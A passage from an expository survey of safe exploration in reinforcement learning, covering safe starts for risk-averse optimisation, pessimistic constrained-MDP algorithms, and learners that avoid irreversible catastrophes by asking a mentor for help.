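If the search starts at 0 with a step size of 0.0001, the first step lands at 5, which is too high. After that, each step lowers the wall by less than 0.0001, so the search takes more than 8,000 steps to come within 0.1 of the answer. With a step size ten times smaller, the search doesn't overshoot, but by the time it reaches a height of 4, it rises by only 0.00002 per step. If the search starts at 10, the slope is never steeper than 1 on the way to the answer, so it can use a step size of 0.01 and arrive in about 600 steps.

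These figures are for a builder who knows every slope exactly, so better sampling wouldn't help the search that starts at 0. Lam and Meesena prove that for some problems, no schedule of constant or shrinking step sizes avoids this trap from a risky start. The number of samples required then grows exponentially as the catastrophe becomes rarer.

Lam and Meesena's remedy is a "safe start", a first decision whose extreme risk is about as low as that of the best decision, or lower. It is usually easy to find because it can be far too cautious, and the search then relaxes it. With both a safe start and a good sampler, the number of samples needed grows more slowly than exponentially, and neither is enough alone. Near the answer, if the builder estimated the slope from one ordinary wave per step, he would get 1 almost every time, but about once in 100,000 steps he would get −99,999 and raise the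 wall by 1,000 units at once. In one of their tests, plain sampling needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be as stable as the better sampler.

The proofs require a reliable simulator, an objective with no local minima besides the global minimum, and extreme events whose probability falls exponentially with their size. Some disasters, such as financial crashes, may not meet the last condition. The walls that fail are also simulated, so a risky start wastes only time. Someone who learns by acting in the real world has a stronger reason to start safely.

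### Optimism when a mistake can't be undone

Optimism in learning works well when mistakes are small. Suppose a captain has sold at one port many times for an average of 100 coins, and once at another for 90. Prices at the second port could plausibly average 130, so an optimistic captain goes back there. If the average is 90, he earns 10 coins less per visit, on average, while he finds out.

The same rule is dangerous when the uncertain quantity is a hazard. The lowest plausible hazard for an untried route is zero, and safe trips leave it there, so an optimistic captain would have no reason to avoid the route until his ship sank.

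Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a simple problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner chooses once between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. An optimistic learner may choose the action that leads to permanent low reward, while a learner that refuses untried actions may never get the high reward.

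Most theoretical results avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every mistake, either because it can always find its way back or because someone periodically resets it. Others compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current position, so a learner that has already caused an irreversible catastrophe can still count as optimal.

A learner can also score well on the usual measure of success while causing catastrophes. Researchers measure regret, the total reward a learner misses compared with a good policy, and aim for an average regret per step that falls to zero. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, it might be 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. That is a good result if each unit of regret is a small loss, but not if each is a catastrophe.

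### Favourable estimates for reward, unfavourable ones for safety

A learner can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about danger at the same time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, apply this idea to constrained MDPs whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all unknown. The learner plays many episodes of fixed length, each from a fresh start, and the expected safety cost of an episode must not exceed a limit τ. It already has one policy whose expected cost, c₀, is strictly below the limit. Before each episode, it does the following:

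1. From all earlier episodes, estimate the reward and cost of each action in each state, and how often the action leads to each next state.
2. Calculate a margin of error for each action, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N tries.
3. Add a multiple of the margin to the estimated reward, so that little-tried actions look attractive.
4. Add another multiple to the estimated cost, so that they also look dangerous.
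5. Work out the cost of the known safe policy from these unfavourable figures. If it isn't below the midpoint between c₀ and τ, run the safe policy again.
6. Otherwise, take all the policies whose unfavourable cost estimate is within the limit, and run the one with the highest favourable reward estimate.

The reward bonus must be larger when c₀ is close to τ, because pessimism about cost then rules out more of the good policies. With a probability as close to 1 as the planner likes, every policy the learner runs stays within the limit. The learner's total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so running 100 times as many episodes reduces the average regret per episode to about a tenth.

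Liu and colleagues call this "zero constraint violation", but catastrophes can still happen because the limit applies to the expected cost. If the cost is 1 when the vessel sinks and the limit is 0.001 per trip, a policy that sinks one vessel in every thousand trips stays within the limit. The fresh start also means that somebody replaces each lost vessel.

The margins are also far too wide for rare events. Suppose each trip is an episode, the limit is 0.001 and the safe policy is the long route, with a hazard of 0.0001. For a programme of a billion trips and 95% confidence, the owner must, under the formulas, take the long route for about 540 million trips, losing about 54,000 vessels, before she may try anything else. Even then, she could take an untried route only at random, on about one trip in 23,000. Margins designed for rare events would shrink much faster, and tens of thousands of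 trips might be enough for the first stage.

If a strictly safe policy is known to exist but hasn't been identified, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a fixed amount, however many episodes there are. But that total lets very safe episodes cancel out dangerous ones, which is reasonable for cumulative harms such as pollution but not for single disasters such as shipwrecks.

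Later work extends the method to problems with too many states to list. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that when the learner still knows little, there may be no policy that satisfies the pessimistic limit, so the learner needs a safe policy to fall back on. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) also considers optimism about an uncertain safety limit, for cases where some violations are acceptable in return for faster learning. The average violation per episode then falls to zero, but the total can keep growing, so the optimistic version is unsuitable when a single violation is fatal.

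All these learners have to try an action to find out about it, but a learner can avoid some of the risk if nearby states tend to be similar. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) use a statistical model to judge unvisited states from measurements taken close by. Their algorithm enters a state only when it is confident that the state is safe and has a safe way out, so it never finds a good region that can be reached only through a dangerous one. They prove that it explores everything it can reach safely, and they demonstrate it on digital maps of terrain.

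A method that learns a cautious policy may not be cautious while it learns. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses optimism to quickly find a policy with a good CVaR, the average payoff in the worst cases. When the method evaluates a plan, it shifts probability from the worst outcomes to the best ones, which encourages exploration. The final policy may be very careful, but the learner can have many disasters before finding it, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable at sea.

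### Asking someone who knows

A learner with no safe policy and no simulator may still be able to ask for help. In *When to Ask for Help* by Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), simulated robots learn to recognise states they can't leave on their own, such as when an object has fallen off the table, and call for somebody to intervene. This works because a person can put the object back, but a learner that risks something irreversible, such as a shipwreck, needs help before it makes the mistake.

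Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how to act when the probability of catastrophe is unknown. In each round, the learner faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never observes. Its score is the product of these probabilities over all rounds. The learner aims to bring its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as close as possible to the mentor's, while asking for help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

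They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose a million situations are spread evenly along a line with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the rest. A learner that asks the mentor 100 times must guess in at least 99% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million rounds is about 4 in a million, although the mentor would certainly have survived.

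Two assumptions make the task possible. The first is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, with an extra risk no greater than a constant times the difference between the situations. For instance, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless.

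The learner keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It follows a policy drawn from the list if the situation is similar enough to an earlier one in which the mentor recommended the same action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The weighted list makes mistakes infrequent, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. The learner uses a stricter test for longer runs, so the total extra risk falls towards zero, not just the average risk per round.

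A learner that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else, so the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues also considers reward. It proves that a similar learner also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor on average, even in an MDP with irreversible moves and infinitely many states. This is because the learner relies only on the mentor's answers, never on the risks themselves, so its guarantee holds for every possible pattern of risks at once. It therefore seldom ends up in states the mentor would have avoided, whatever makes those states bad.

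The number of questions may be impractically large. It grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Leaving constants aside, a million steps require about 32,000 questions if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built yet.

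*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a pessimistic learner that does not use a measure of similarity. The learner starts with a large collection of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. It keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a fraction β of the total probability, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor's policy looks likely to do much better, and it always asks when every option might bring no reward.

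Cohen and Hutter prove that this learner is unlikely to cause anything that has never happened before. For any such event, the collection includes a model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no experience can count as evidence against this model. If β is high enough to keep the model among those the learner considers, the learner avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

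The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the rival's initial probability. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee that the chance of failure is at most 1%. The proof assumes that the true model is in the collection, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple collections.

Even with such extreme pessimism, the learner matches the mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. It can even outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the learner comes to prefer the better one. But these results hold only in the limit of endless experience and don't establish how long the learner takes to get there.

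Both approaches make the learner only as safe as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that he would never take himself. Asking him what he would do is therefore safer than relying on him to step in when something looks wrong.
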